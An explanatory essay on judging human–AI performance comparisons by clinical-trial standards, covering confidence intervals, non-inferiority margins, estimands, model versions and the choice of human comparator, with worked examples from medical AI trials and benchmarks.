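# Comparing AI with Humans by the Standards of Clinical Trials

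## What trials require before two treatments are called equally good

Human–AI comparisons give an artificial intelligence (AI) system and people the same kind of work and measure the difference in their results. Researchers have run them on medical diagnosis, office tasks, driving and computer security. People cite the results to argue that a system is as good as a professional, or better, or no more harmful than the people it would replace. For dangerous tasks, the reassuring claim is instead that the system still performs worse than experts.

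All of these are claims about a difference between two groups of results. Doctors, drug companies and regulators have argued over such claims for decades, and those arguments led to rules for what a study must show before two treatments can be called equally good. Under these rules, finding that two treatments "did not differ significantly" is not enough, but a treatment can pass even if it is shown to be slightly worse than the other.

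### The parts of a trial

A clinical trial compares treatments in groups of people, called arms. One arm gets the new treatment, and the control arm gets the comparator, which may be a placebo (a dummy pill), a treatment already in use, or nothing at all. When researchers test an AI system against humans, the system takes the place of the new treatment, and the comparator is the humans, with their skills, tools and time. Without a control arm, it is hard to judge a system that diagnoses 86% of cases correctly. That result may be excellent or poor, depending on how hard the cases were, and the simplest way to find out is to have doctors attempt similar cases.

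Drug trials assign patients to treatments at random. If doctors chose, they might give sicker patients the older, familiar drug, which would make the new one look better than it is. According to ICH's *Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (1998), a guideline shared by regulators in Europe, Japan and the United States, randomisation tends to produce groups that are similar in whatever affects the outcome, known or unknown. It also gives statisticians a sound basis for calculating how large a difference could have arisen by chance. Comparisons with AI can often do without randomisation, because a radiologist and an AI system can read the same X-rays. Using the same cases for both doesn't work when the outcome is a patient's recovery, since each patient can follow only one course of treatment, or when the same doctor is to work with and without an AI system, since nobody can diagnose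 a case afresh after seeing it once.

Prespecification means writing down what will count as success before the data come in. ICH asks for a protocol that fixes the hypothesis, the main features of the analysis and, as a rule, a single primary endpoint, the outcome used to judge the treatment. This is meant to stop a team from running many tests and then choosing a chance result as its headline. Krishnamachari (2026) points out in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* that twenty independent tests at the usual 5% level will produce one "significant" difference on average even when no real difference exists. Medical researchers still change their outcomes despite rules against it. Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the commentary on a reporting checklist that many journals endorse, cite a comparison of 102 trials with their protocols,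 which found that 62% of the published reports had changed, introduced or omitted at least one primary outcome. The temptation is, if anything, greater in AI research, because running a model on one more test is easy.

A trial has internal validity when the difference between its arms comes from the treatments and not from a flaw in the design, such as graders who knew which answers were the machine's. It has external validity when the result holds for other patients, doctors and places. Hopewell and colleagues point out that the rules on who may enter a trial do not affect internal validity, because investigators apply them before randomisation, but are central to external validity.

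A comparison can have internal validity without external validity. In *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026), blinded raters scored an AI and a human consultation on the same case. They put the AI ahead in 107 of 115 scorings, behind in 5 and level in 3. A result that lopsided is unlikely to be luck, and blinding guards against prejudice for or against machines. But the patients were simulated, so the AI's advantage might not hold in a real hearing clinic. That is a question of external validity, and scoring more simulated cases would not answer it.

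### Three claims and the interval each one needs

A trial observes only a sample of patients, and a different sample would have given a slightly different gap between the arms. The 95% confidence interval accounts for this variation by giving the range of true differences compatible with the data. Strictly, the 95% means that if researchers repeated the whole experiment many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true difference. For two percentages from separate sets of cases, the standard interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed difference. The standard error is the square root of p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂, where p is the share of correct answers in each arm and n is its number of cases.

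D is the AI system's result minus the humans', so a positive D favours the AI. Δ is the non-inferiority margin, the largest shortfall the investigators will accept. A trial tries to refute a null hypothesis, and each of the three claims requires refuting a different one.

| Claim | Null hypothesis to refute | Where the 95% interval for D must lie |
|---|---|---|
| Superiority | D is zero or less | Wholly above 0 |
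| Non-inferiority | D is −Δ or less | Wholly above −Δ |
| Equivalence | D is −Δ or less, or +Δ or more | Wholly between −Δ and +Δ |

The positions in the last column are those of EMA's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), a draft with which the European Medicines Agency means to replace its rules from 2000 and 2005. In each case they hold the chance of a false claim to 2.5%. (Superiority can of course run the other way. If the interval lies wholly below zero, the humans are superior.)

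The second row reverses the usual burden of proof. A non-inferiority trial starts from the presumption that the new treatment is worse by at least the margin, and the sponsor has to produce enough data to reject that presumption. An equivalence trial must also rule out a large advantage for the new treatment. The US Food and Drug Administration notes in *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) that a drug much better than its comparator is non-inferior to it but not equivalent.

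The word "non-inferior" needs care when applied to AI, because drug trials use it for two different aims. Drug companies mostly run non-inferiority trials because giving patients a placebo would be unethical. They compare the new drug with one that works, and if it comes close enough, they infer that it would have beaten a placebo. The FDA warns that a drug can pass this test without being as effective as the comparator, or even nearly as effective. The EMA calls the aim of showing that a drug would beat a placebo absolute efficacy. It separates this from relative efficacy, where the sponsor has to show that the new treatment is not worse than the old by more than a clinically acceptable amount. "AI matches doctors" is a claim about relative efficacy, so the largest loss of accuracy the trial allows has to be one that patients could accept, even if that margin is hard to derive.

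### Why "no significant difference" does not show equality

Suppose an AI system is right in 86 of 100 cases and doctors are right in 90 of another 100. The difference is −4 points, with a standard error of about 4.6 points and a 95% confidence interval from about −13 to +5, which includes zero. The p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if there were no true difference, is about 0.38, far above the conventional threshold of 0.05. The difference is therefore "not significant", and a press officer might write that the system performed as well as the doctors.

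But the interval also includes −13, so the data are compatible with anything from 13 more errors per hundred patients to 5 fewer. At a margin of 10 points, they don't show that the system is non-inferior, let alone equivalent. They don't show that it is worse either, because a hundred cases per arm were too few to tell.

ICH calls it "inappropriate" to conclude equivalence or non-inferiority from a non-significant test, and statisticians in many fields have tried to stop this practice. *Statistical significance and its critics* traces the standard objection, "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence", to a paper by Altman and Bland, and explains that a test may have had little chance of reaching significance even if a meaningful effect existed. Halsey (2025) likewise tells biologists in *Saying 'no' with confidence* that a conventional p-value can be evidence only against the null hypothesis,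 never for it.

Treating a non-significant difference as equality also rewards bad studies, because a study with fewer cases is more likely to miss a real difference between an AI system and doctors. With 43 right out of 50 against 45 out of 50, the percentages are the same as before, but the interval widens to about −17 to +9 percentage points.

Published work on AI contains nearly the same mistake. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic performance comparison* (Takita, Kabata and colleagues, 2025) pooled 83 studies of generative AI in diagnosis, 17 of which compared it with physicians. Non-expert physicians were 0.6 points more accurate than the AI models, with an interval from 14.5 points less accurate to 15.7 points more, and a p-value of 0.93. Osaka Metropolitan University announced the result in 2025 under the title *Generative AI's diagnostic capabilities comparable to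 non-specialist doctors*. The high p-value reflects only how close the estimate was to zero. It isn't strong support for equality, because the interval still allows for the AI models being 15 points less accurate than the physicians.

The models scored 9.9 points lower than physicians of all kinds, with an interval from 22.0 points lower to 2.3 points higher, and this was also reported as "no significant difference". Only the 15.8-point shortfall against experts was significant. The results for individual models are hard to interpret for the same reason. GPT-4, which 11 articles compared with physicians, was significantly worse than the experts, but GPT-4o, which only one article compared with physicians, was not. GPT-4o may have been better, or one article may not have been enough to detect a shortfall. The studies end in June 2024 and the models are long obsolete, so the figures don't show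 what AI can do now.

### The same percentages with ten times the cases

Now suppose the AI system is right in 860 of 1,000 cases and the doctors in 900 of another 1,000. The difference is still −4 points, but the interval has shrunk to about −6.8 to −1.2. It excludes zero, with a p-value of about 0.006, so the system is significantly worse than the doctors. At a 10-point margin, the system is also non-inferior because the whole interval is above −10, and equivalent because the interval is also below +10.

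A system can be both worse and non-inferior if it has a real shortfall that is smaller than the margin, the largest shortfall people have agreed to tolerate. The FDA lists this outcome among six possible results of a non-inferiority trial and describes the drug as "actually inferior" even though it meets the standard. Whether a system is called non-inferior therefore depends on the margin. With a margin of 5 points instead of 10, the same 2,000 answers would not show that the system is non-inferior.

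With large samples, differences too small to matter are often statistically significant. Two treatments, or a machine and a profession, hardly ever perform identically, and according to *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, a larger sample would very likely have turned a given non-significant effect into a significant one. AI researchers can often collect very large samples. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own computation, had more than 11,000 paired trials, enough for an interval to exclude chance even when the effect is far too small to matter. The researchers tested for equivalence instead, and reported the tightest margin their data would support rather than fixing one.

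For the doctors and the AI system above, that figure would be about 6.8 points, which is more useful to a reader than the word "significant" alone. The reader would still have to judge whether 6.8 points is acceptable. The EMA is also wary of basing conclusions on the edge of an observed interval. Doing so amounts to testing smaller and smaller margins until one fails, which can raise the rate of false claims when a trial has further endpoints to test.

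Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) applied these rules outside medicine in *Humans vs. Machines*. They had nine AI models reverse engineer two programs, that is, work out what each program does from its compiled form. They scored each attempt on seven points of understanding and compared the models with the ten best of 48 human analysts on each program, with a stated margin of one point. As a group, three leading commercial models trailed by 1.5 points on one program, with a lower bound of −2.21, and failed. On the other they trailed by 0.43, with a lower bound of −0.92, and passed with a p-value of 0.0288. Doria and colleagues allowed a 5% chance of a false claim; at the 2.5% that drug regulators expect, the group would have failed on the second program too. Individually, GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 from this group and the open-weight model Kimi K3 passed on both programs, and would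 have done so at the 2.5% level. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the third member of the commercial group, passed on neither.

Regulators want the margin and the error rate set in advance because so much depends on them. Sponsors sometimes try to rescue a failed superiority trial by presenting it afterwards as a non-inferiority trial, but the EMA will rarely accept this because the sponsor has already seen the interval. If the lower bound is −6.8, the trial succeeds with a margin of 7 points and fails with a margin of 6, and no one can tell whether the sponsor's reasons for choosing 7 came before or after the result. Sponsors may show non-inferiority first and then test for superiority, which is the same test with a margin of zero, if the protocol specifies that order.

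A headline such as "AI matches doctors" can rest on any of these findings. The study may have shown superiority that someone reported modestly, equivalence, or non-inferiority with a margin so wide that the AI passed despite being demonstrably worse. Or it may have found only a non-significant difference in a small sample, or reported two percentages with no confidence interval. Which conclusion a study can support depends on its design: the exact question, the version of the system tested, the people it is compared with, the endpoint, the margin, the number of cases and of people, whether the graders know whose answer they are grading, and whether the test could have detected a difference.

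## Defining the question and the AI system under test

Two teams can analyse the same drug trial and report different effects without either making a mistake. If one counts the patients who stopped taking the drug and the other leaves them out, they are estimating different quantities. Statisticians call the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate its estimand. ICH added estimands to its rules in a 2019 addendum, which FDA issued in the United States as *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021). Under the addendum, investigators define the estimand first and then choose the design and analysis to fit it, so that they don't base the question on whichever data are easiest to collect.

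*Incorporating estimands into meta-analyses of clinical trials* (2025) lists five attributes of an estimand: population, treatment, variable (the endpoint), population-level summary, and strategies for intercurrent events (events after treatment starts that change what the result means). *Estimand frameworks for causal inference in clinical research and regulatory decision making* (2026) counts only the first four and argues that treating the fifth as an attribute is a misreading of the addendum. Either way, a protocol has to cover all five.

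Take an AI system that reads the messages patients send to their doctors and picks out those that need a reply the same day, a job that nurses do now. A protocol might fill in the attributes like this:

| Attribute | Choice for the triage system |
|---|---|
| Population | Messages to 20 general practices that need a same-day reply, at any hour and in any language |
| Treatments | One named version of the system working alone, against triage nurses with their usual records and time |
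| Variable | Whether the message gets a same-day label |
| Population-level summary | The AI's percentage of correct labels minus the nurses' |
| Intercurrent events | If a nurse overrides the system, its original label still counts |

Changing any row changes the question. A trial with only daytime messages in English would test the system on an easier job. If the nurses miss 2% of urgent messages and the system misses 4%, the result can be summarized as a difference of 2 percentage points or as twice as many misses. The EMA therefore wants the summary and the non-inferiority margin on the same scale. Because this population contains only urgent messages, a system that labelled everything urgent would score 100%, so the investigators would need a second estimand for non-urgent messages.

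### AI alone and AI-assisted

News reports about AI and doctors often mix up questions that differ in the treatment being tested. A clinic that wants to hand a task to AI needs to know how AI alone compares with a human alone. If it wants to buy a tool for its staff, it needs to compare people who have the tool with people who don't. To decide whether to keep a person involved, it needs to compare AI alone with AI-assisted work. Answering one question doesn't answer the others. For instance, the Swedish MASAI trial of breast screening compared AI-supported reading of mammograms with the usual reading by two radiologists, so it can't show how the AI would do by itself.

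*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) collected data on all three comparisons. The researchers gave 70 US doctors up to six written cases to diagnose in an hour. The AI was GPT-4 with a custom prompt that told it to analyse the case, compare its analysis with the doctor's and criticise both. The researchers randomised the doctors, one small group at a time, to two arms. In one, 27 doctors saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. In the other, 43 doctors first answered using conventional resources such as Google and medical reference sites, then consulted the AI and could revise their answers. Physicians who did not know the source of an answer scored it on a 19-point scale.

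Doctors who had not yet consulted the AI averaged 75%. Those who saw its analysis first averaged 85%, a gain of 9.9 points with a 95% interval from 4.7 to 15. Those who consulted it second ended at 82%, a gain of 6.8 points with an interval from 4.0 to 9.6. So assistance helped. The AI's own answers averaged 87%, about 12 points above the unaided doctors. (The abstract gives 90%, which is close to the median of 89.5%.)

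It is less clear whether AI alone did better than doctors using it. The AI was ahead by 2 points in one arm and 5 in the other, and Everett and colleagues report no significant difference (p = 0.20). They scored only 30 of the AI's own answers, too few to conclude that the doctors matched it. A journalist could write from this trial that AI outscores doctors or that AI helps doctors, and either claim would be true of these six cases. Writing that doctors with AI do as well as AI alone would repeat the mistake of treating a non-significant difference as equality.

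The trial was also better suited to answering some of these questions than others. Its primary outcome was the difference between the two ways of working, and it was sized to detect a difference of 10 points. The observed difference was 3.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 7.6. No arm worked without AI throughout. The 75% comes from the first answers of the doctors who consulted the AI second, so their 6.8-point gain compares the same doctors before and after they consulted it. A second look at a case might have raised their scores somewhat even without AI.

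In an earlier trial by members of the same group, with the same cases and scoring, access to ordinary GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' scores, and the doctors scored significantly lower than the model alone. Results like this have led some doctors to ask whether a supervising physician might make care worse. According to Medical Economics, an essay published in *JAMA* in August 2026 argued that AI alone could soon provide better care than physicians, with or without AI, on at least some tasks. epocrates reports that one of the essay's four authors runs an AI clinic company and another has invested in that company and in OpenAI. The essay is a forecast, and researchers would need trials with AI alone as a full arm to test it.

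### Overrides, stray chatbots and updates

In drug trials, the usual intercurrent events are that patients stop the drug, take another one as well, or die. The addendum separates these from missing data. If a computer loses the record of a triage decision, that is missing data. The decision is still well defined, and the statistician has to work around the gap. A nurse overriding the system is an intercurrent event, because the data are complete but someone has to decide whether the success or failure they record is the nurse's or the system's.

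Suppose that the trial sends 1,000 urgent messages to each arm at random. The nurses label 920 correctly. The AI system labels 880 correctly, but a nurse on duty overrides 70 of its labels, putting right 60 that were wrong and spoiling 10 that were right. The addendum describes several strategies for such an event, and three of them give these results:

| Strategy | What counts as a success | AI arm | Difference from nurses (95% interval) |
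|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | The final label is right, whoever chose it | 93% | +1 (−1.3 to +3.3) |
| Hypothetical | The label would have been right with no overrides | 88% | −4 (−6.6 to −1.4) |
| Composite | The label is right and nobody overrode it | 87% | −5 (−7.7 to −2.3) |

With a margin of 3 points, the system is non-inferior in the first row and significantly worse than the nurses in the other two, although it produced the same labels each time. The treatment policy result is useful to a practice that will keep a nurse on duty, but a practice that plans to let the system run unattended needs the hypothetical result. With software, the hypothetical result is unusually easy to get because the system's original label stays on file. In a drug trial, statisticians have to model what would have happened to a patient who hadn't taken the extra medicine. They would have to do the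 same here if the endpoint were the patient's health, since the override may have affected it.

The composite strategy makes most sense when the event is a bad outcome. In drug trials, the event is often death. For the triage system, it might be a failure to return any label, and leaving those messages out would overstate the system's performance.

The while-on-treatment strategy uses only what happened before the event. Here that is the system's original label, so the result is again 88%. The principal stratum strategy restricts the comparison to messages on which no nurse would override the system. The system got 870 of those 930 right, or 93.5%, but this shouldn't be compared with the nurses' 92%, because the control arm handled different messages and nobody knows which of them would have led to an override. The addendum warns against comparing groups selected by what actually happened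 to them, because they may have differed from the start.

In a second kind of event, people in the control arm use AI on their own. Suppose doctors diagnose 80% of cases correctly without AI and 90% with it, but those in the control arm consult a chatbot on 40% of their cases and benefit just as much. The control arm then scores 84%, and the measured benefit of AI falls from 10 points to 6. Under a treatment policy strategy, 6 points correctly measures what official access adds when staff already use chatbots, but it understates what AI adds to unaided work.

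In a non-inferiority trial, an inferior system can pass if people in the comparison group copy its output. Suppose a triage system is right on 84% of urgent messages and nurses on 92%. If the nurses copy the system's label 40% of the time, their score drops to 88.8%. This reduces the system's measured shortfall from 8 points to 4.8, so it would pass as non-inferior in a large trial with a margin of 6 points. For this reason, the EMA says investigators should not use a treatment policy strategy when participants switch to the treatment they are being compared with.

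Excluding participants who did not follow the instructions is a poor remedy because they may differ from the rest, and it can change a trial's result. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, six doctors, all in the arm that consulted the AI second, did not follow the instructions on every case. With all doctors included, the arm that saw the AI's analysis first was 57 seconds faster per case, which was not statistically significant. Without those six, the difference was 92 seconds, which was significant.

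The third event is an update to the model during the study. If a system is right 85% of the time before an update and 91% after it, and the update comes halfway through, the trial's overall figure will be 88%, which is wrong for both versions. Investigators can avoid this by keeping the version fixed, or they can analyse only the data from before the update, which leaves a smaller sample. They can also define the treatment to include updates, much as the addendum lets a protocol define a background drug as "dosed as required", so that a change of dose is no longer an intercurrent event. The treatment would then be the vendor's service as it changes over the study period. That may be what a hospital is buying, but the result would not be a definite measure of any one version's performance.

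### Describing an AI system as precisely as a drug

A drug trial reports the substance, dose and schedule, so another team can give the same treatment years later. The name "ChatGPT" doesn't identify an AI system that precisely, because it covers many versions. To repeat a test of an AI system, researchers need the exact version of the model, its prompts and tools, and its computing budget, including whether it was set to reason at length before answering. They also need the number of attempts it had at each case and the rule for choosing among them. These settings make up the model's elicitation, which is how the testers drew performance out of it.

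The rule for choosing a final answer from several attempts can matter as much as the model. Suppose a model gets a yes-or-no question right 60% of the time and its attempts are independent. It scores 60% with one attempt and about 68% with a majority vote of five. If the testers count a question as solved whenever any of the five attempts is right, it scores 99%, but that rule can't be used in a clinic because it requires someone who already knows the right answer. Real gains are usually smaller than these because attempts by the same model tend to share errors.

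In a study by Everett and colleagues, the cases called for three next steps, but the AI system proposed seven without ranking them, so the scorers took the first three. The order of the inputs also affected the AI. When it received the doctor's answers along with the case, its supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases. When it answered first, its list included all three of a doctor's diagnoses for the same case in only 3%. The AI that gave second opinions was in effect a different treatment from the AI that scored 87% alone, though both used the same model and prompt.

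*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), first posted in May 2026 and revised in September, measured how far the models tested in published papers trailed the best ones available. From 112,303 records dated January 2022 to April 2026, it used a language model to pick out 18,574 papers that tested named language models on applied tasks, in fields such as medicine, law, coding and education. It compared the models on an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks and puts GPT-5 at 150. The best model in the median paper scored 10.45 points below the best one publicly available at the time of testing, which is more than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. This lag grew by about 4 points a year, and in early 2026 the most common main model was still GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024.

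The size of that gap depends on a guess about when testing took place. Only 18.4% of the papers with readable full text reported a date, and for the rest Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing happened 180 days before publication. In the 746 papers that gave a usable date and tested a model with a score, the median gap was 3.52 points, about a third as large. The lag stayed above zero under every assumption they tried, so its existence is well supported even though its size is uncertain.

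The findings on elicitation concern what papers disclose. Among papers whose main model could reason at length, 21.2% of full texts and 2.2% of abstracts reported whether that mode was on. Among papers whose model could use tools, 5.6% of full texts reported whether it had access to them. Some of these models may have had both extended reasoning and tools, but readers can't tell. Even so, an estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" or language models in general.

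The audit found no sign that papers with negative conclusions owe their results to older models. The gap was 0.29 points smaller in those papers than in papers with positive conclusions, with an interval that included zero. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the tests, so they don't know which conclusions a current model would overturn. They illustrate how far weak settings might lower a score with an example that goes from 80.8% to 9.9% on a set of software repairs in nine steps. But six of the steps are estimates, and the three measured steps also switch to an older model, so the example can't show the effect of elicitation alone. Poor elicitation is most dangerous when a low score is reassuring, as in tests of whether a model can help with an attack.

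### What the reporting standards require

Medical researchers already have guidelines for describing an AI intervention. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* sets out CONSORT-AI, which adds 14 items to the CONSORT checklist for trial reports. Under CONSORT-AI, investigators should describe the system, the instructions and skills people need to use it, the setting, and the handling of inputs and outputs. Under SPIRIT-AI, the equivalent for trial protocols, they should state in advance the system's intended use, its input data, how people will interact with it, and the plan for handling updates.

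Compliance is generally good, but *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* found that only about 20% of 65 trials reported which version of the algorithm they had tested, the item that matters most here. Only 3 of 52 journals required or recommended CONSORT-AI. Both checklists apply only to clinical trials. According to Gringras and Salahshoor, no existing medical checklist covers the most common kind of evaluation, in which researchers test a commercial model on a set of tasks without running a trial. They propose a 13-item checklist, VERSIO-AI, which includes the model version, test date, reasoning mode and tools.

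*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) goes further for one type of study, offering 33 guidelines for trials that randomly assign people to have access to AI or not. They cover comparisons of AI-assisted and unassisted work in any field, but not tests of AI alone. Researchers should fix the model version, give both arms the same interface apart from the AI, and log what participants actually use. The main analysis should compare people by the group they were assigned to. A second analysis should estimate the effect on those who use AI when assigned to it and not otherwise. In the example of the doctors who used chatbots they weren't assigned, dividing the 6-point difference in scores by the 60-percentage-point gap in AI use (0.6) gives the true effect of 10 points. This works only if assignment affects scores solely through AI use. The title or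 abstract should also state whether the trial aims to show superiority, non-inferiority or equivalence.

The most demanding guideline lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.005 for new causal claims about AI, because early studies in a young field set precedents and researchers can analyse their data in many ways until they find a significant result. Large preregistered trials and direct replications may use a looser threshold. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, both gains over unaided doctors had p-values below 0.001 and would easily meet the stricter threshold. The trial also found that seeing the AI's analysis first led to better final diagnoses and next steps than seeing it second, but with a p-value of 0.026, that finding would count only as suggestive.

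Under the stricter threshold, a trial needs about 70% more participants to keep the same 80% chance of detecting a given effect. Nobody has yet shown that studies following the full set of guidelines are more reliable.

### Is a fixed version worth testing?

An obvious objection to testing a fixed version is that by the time the trial is published, its results, however precise, describe a product that no one uses any more. Everett and colleagues enrolled doctors between December 2024 and January 2025 and published in a journal in 2026, by which time much stronger models had replaced GPT-4. According to the 33 guidelines themselves, AI systems change faster than traditional experiments can follow.

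Letting the version change during the trial doesn't make the result any more current on publication, and nobody could say which model it described. An old result for a known version can still be useful, especially if the model did well. If a 2024 model outperformed nurses at triage, its successors probably do too, although an update can make a model worse at a particular task. Failure by the 2024 model would be only weak evidence about a model released two years later.

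Some findings may also still hold after the model is replaced. Everett and colleagues argue that their doctors benefited from the AI, unlike those in the earlier trial, because of how the new system worked with them. GPT-4 alone scored about the same in both trials, with medians of 92% and 89.5%, so a better model can't explain the gain. Their inference is reasonable, but the two groups of doctors also differed in experience, since 32% in the earlier trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the later one.

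The most practical reply is to design a test that researchers can repeat. When testing AI alone, they can keep the cases, scoring rules and human answers and run each new version with little extra work, provided that the cases stay out of the models' training data. Everett and colleagues reused the unpublished cases from the earlier trial, and unaided doctors scored almost the same both times, 74% and 75%, which suggests that a human baseline can hold for at least a year or so. Tests of doctors working with AI are harder to repeat, because each new model has to be tested with doctors who have never seen the cases.

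## Choosing the human comparator

In the review by Takita and colleagues, AI models trailed non-expert physicians by 0.6 points and experts by 15.8. A press office could quote either figure as the gap between AI and doctors. Drug companies face a similar choice, since a new painkiller that easily beats a placebo may do badly against morphine. Regulators therefore ask a sponsor to justify its choice of control group as well as its result.

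### Five kinds of control

ICH's *Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2000) sorts control groups into five types. The first four in the table are concurrent, meaning that investigators recruit the control group for the same trial as the treatment group and follow both over the same period. The fifth, an external control, comes from outside the trial.

| Type of control | In a drug trial | In a test of AI |
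|---|---|---|
| Placebo | A dummy pill that looks like the drug | A dummy tool or, more often, people working with no help |
| No treatment | Patients who get nothing and know it | People on a waiting list for the system |
| Dose | The same drug at a lower dose | A weaker model, or the same model with less computing |
| Active | An established drug | A practising professional |
| External | Patients from an earlier study or another place | Published human scores |

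Each type of comparator supports a different claim. A placebo lets researchers separate the effect of a drug's ingredients from the effect of expecting to get better. People who work without AI are an imperfect placebo group because they usually know they lack it and may try less hard. A comparison with a weaker model can show that a more capable model gets better results, but it does not measure how either compares with people. Only a comparison with professionals in the same trial gives direct evidence that a system is as good as they are.

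Published human scores are the cheapest control because researchers don't have to pay for new testing, but they are also the weakest, because the people tested may have had different cases, instructions or amounts of time. ICH would restrict external controls to treatments with dramatic effects on diseases that run a predictable course. By that standard, researchers don't need to recruit a new group of people to show that a computer multiplies thousand-digit numbers faster than humans do. But if an AI system scores 88% on an exam where an earlier group of doctors averaged 85%, they would need to test a new group to show that the system outperforms doctors.

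For claims about relative efficacy, the EMA adds that the comparator of most interest is usually the best available treatment, judged by current evidence. It also asks for robust proof that the comparator works in the population under study, with a precise estimate of how well. If nobody has measured how accurately nurses triage a certain kind of message, a system that matches the nurses may still triage those messages poorly.

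Under this rule, the human option must be available to the patient, so the world's leading authority on a rare disease is the best option only for patients who can get an appointment.

ICH also warns that a sponsor can make an active control look weak by giving the established drug at too low a dose or by recruiting patients who have already failed to respond to it. A study of AI can weaken its human comparator in much the same way, by depriving professionals of their usual tools or giving them cases they would normally pass to someone else.

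### Which people, and under what conditions

Suppose a company wants to give its contract review, which junior lawyers do now, to an AI system. For this decision, senior partners are too high a standard of comparison and law students are too low. The system could review contracts less well than the partners and still do better than the junior lawyers.

The same holds for the choice between typical and outstanding people. Doria and colleagues compared AI models with the ten best of 48 analysts on each program, so a model that failed their test may still have been better than most of the analysts. Picking the best people by their scores in the same study also overstates their skill. If 20 equally skilled doctors are each right 60% of the time and attempt 50 cases, the standard error of each score is about 7 points, and the top scorer will typically reach about 73% by luck. Researchers can avoid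 this by choosing the best performers on one set of cases and testing them on another.

Some work is normally done by teams. A hospital, for example, may have several specialists discuss a puzzling case before anyone commits to a diagnosis. A single doctor is then the wrong comparator, particularly if the AI system also combines several attempts into one answer.

The time allowed can determine whether AI or humans score higher. *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gave AI agents and human experts the same machine learning research problems. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the humans. With eight hours, the humans were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the best agent. Agents have since become much stronger, but the study's design is still good because it reports results across the whole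 range of time budgets, whereas a single budget would have shown only one side ahead.

Pay affects how carefully participants work, since a flat fee per case lets them earn more by hurrying, while a bonus for correct answers rewards care. Even a well-paid participant has less at stake than a doctor with a real patient and a licence to lose, so a study can understate how well professionals perform at work. It can also overstate their performance, since participants in a quiet room aren't dealing with interruptions or the end of a night shift.

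Whether the humans may use AI can also change the result. On Everett and colleagues' cases, a new system that scored 80% would beat the unaided doctors, who averaged 75%, but not the assisted doctors, who averaged at least 82%. Under the EMA's rule, a company that claims its system is as good as current practice should compare it with assisted doctors once AI assistance is the best option available. Unaided doctors remain the right comparator for clinics without AI assistance.

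The choice of human comparator depends on the decision the study is meant to inform. If the decision is whether to replace people with AI, the comparator should be the people who do the work now, with their usual tools, colleagues and time. For a driverless car, that means ordinary drivers, including those who are tired.

Decisions about access call for a weaker comparator than a professional. Many people who might use an AI therapist or lawyer cannot afford a human one and would otherwise search the web, ask a relative, or get no help. A system can be much worse than a professional and still help them. A study that finds the system better than these alternatives is useful, but it supports a weaker claim than equality with professionals.

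Questions about capability need a different comparator, because nobody is choosing between the system and a particular group of workers. A researcher who wants to know whether machines can do something that people cannot should compare them with the best people, well equipped and well motivated. A win over hurried novices does not show that skilled people with enough time would also lose.

### Therabot and the waiting list

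Therabot is a chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College built to provide psychotherapy by text. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025) recruited 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned 106 to use Therabot for four weeks and 104 to a waiting list. After eight weeks, depression scores among participants with depression had fallen by an average of 7.9 points in the Therabot group and 4.2 points in the waiting-list group. Anxiety and eating-disorder symptoms also improved more with Therabot.

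This is good evidence about access. Many people wait months for therapy, and those who had the chatbot in the meantime did better than those who didn't. But Dartmouth's announcement described the improvements as comparable to those reported for traditional outpatient therapy, and the press presented the chatbot as a match for human therapists. No therapist treated anyone in this trial, so the comparison with therapists uses results from other studies as an external control.

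The waiting-list arm shows why such a comparison can mislead. People tend to join a trial when they feel bad, and many would feel better a few weeks later without treatment. People who only waited improved by more than half of the 7.9 points seen in the Therabot group, so we can attribute only 3.7 points to Therabot. If patients in a study of human therapists also improved by 7.9 points, but its control group improved by only 2, therapy would have added 5.9 points. A reader who looked only at the treated patients would call the two treatments equal, even though therapy added 2.2 points more than Therabot.

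Subtracting the improvement in each study's control group first is better. If T and H are the average improvements with Therabot and with human therapists, and W₁ and W₂ are those in the corresponding control groups, the indirect comparison estimates (T − W₁) − (H − W₂). But this shows which treatment is better only if the control groups are alike and each treatment works about as well in the other study's patients as in its own.

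Control groups often differ between psychotherapy trials. *Waiting list may be a nocebo condition in psychotherapy trials* (Furukawa, Noma and colleagues, 2014) pooled trials of therapy for depression and found that people on a waiting list did worse than people who simply received no treatment. One possible reason is that people who have been promised help put off looking for it elsewhere. A treatment therefore tends to look more effective when it is tested against a waiting list than against another kind of control.

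An indirect comparison is also less precise, because it includes the uncertainty of both studies. If the 95% interval for each effect extends 3 points on either side, the interval for their difference extends about 4.2 points.

Heinz and colleagues also reported that participants rated their bond with Therabot about as highly as patients rate their bond with human therapists, but the human ratings again came from other studies. People may judge a chatbot by a more generous standard than a person, and only a trial that included both could show whether they do.

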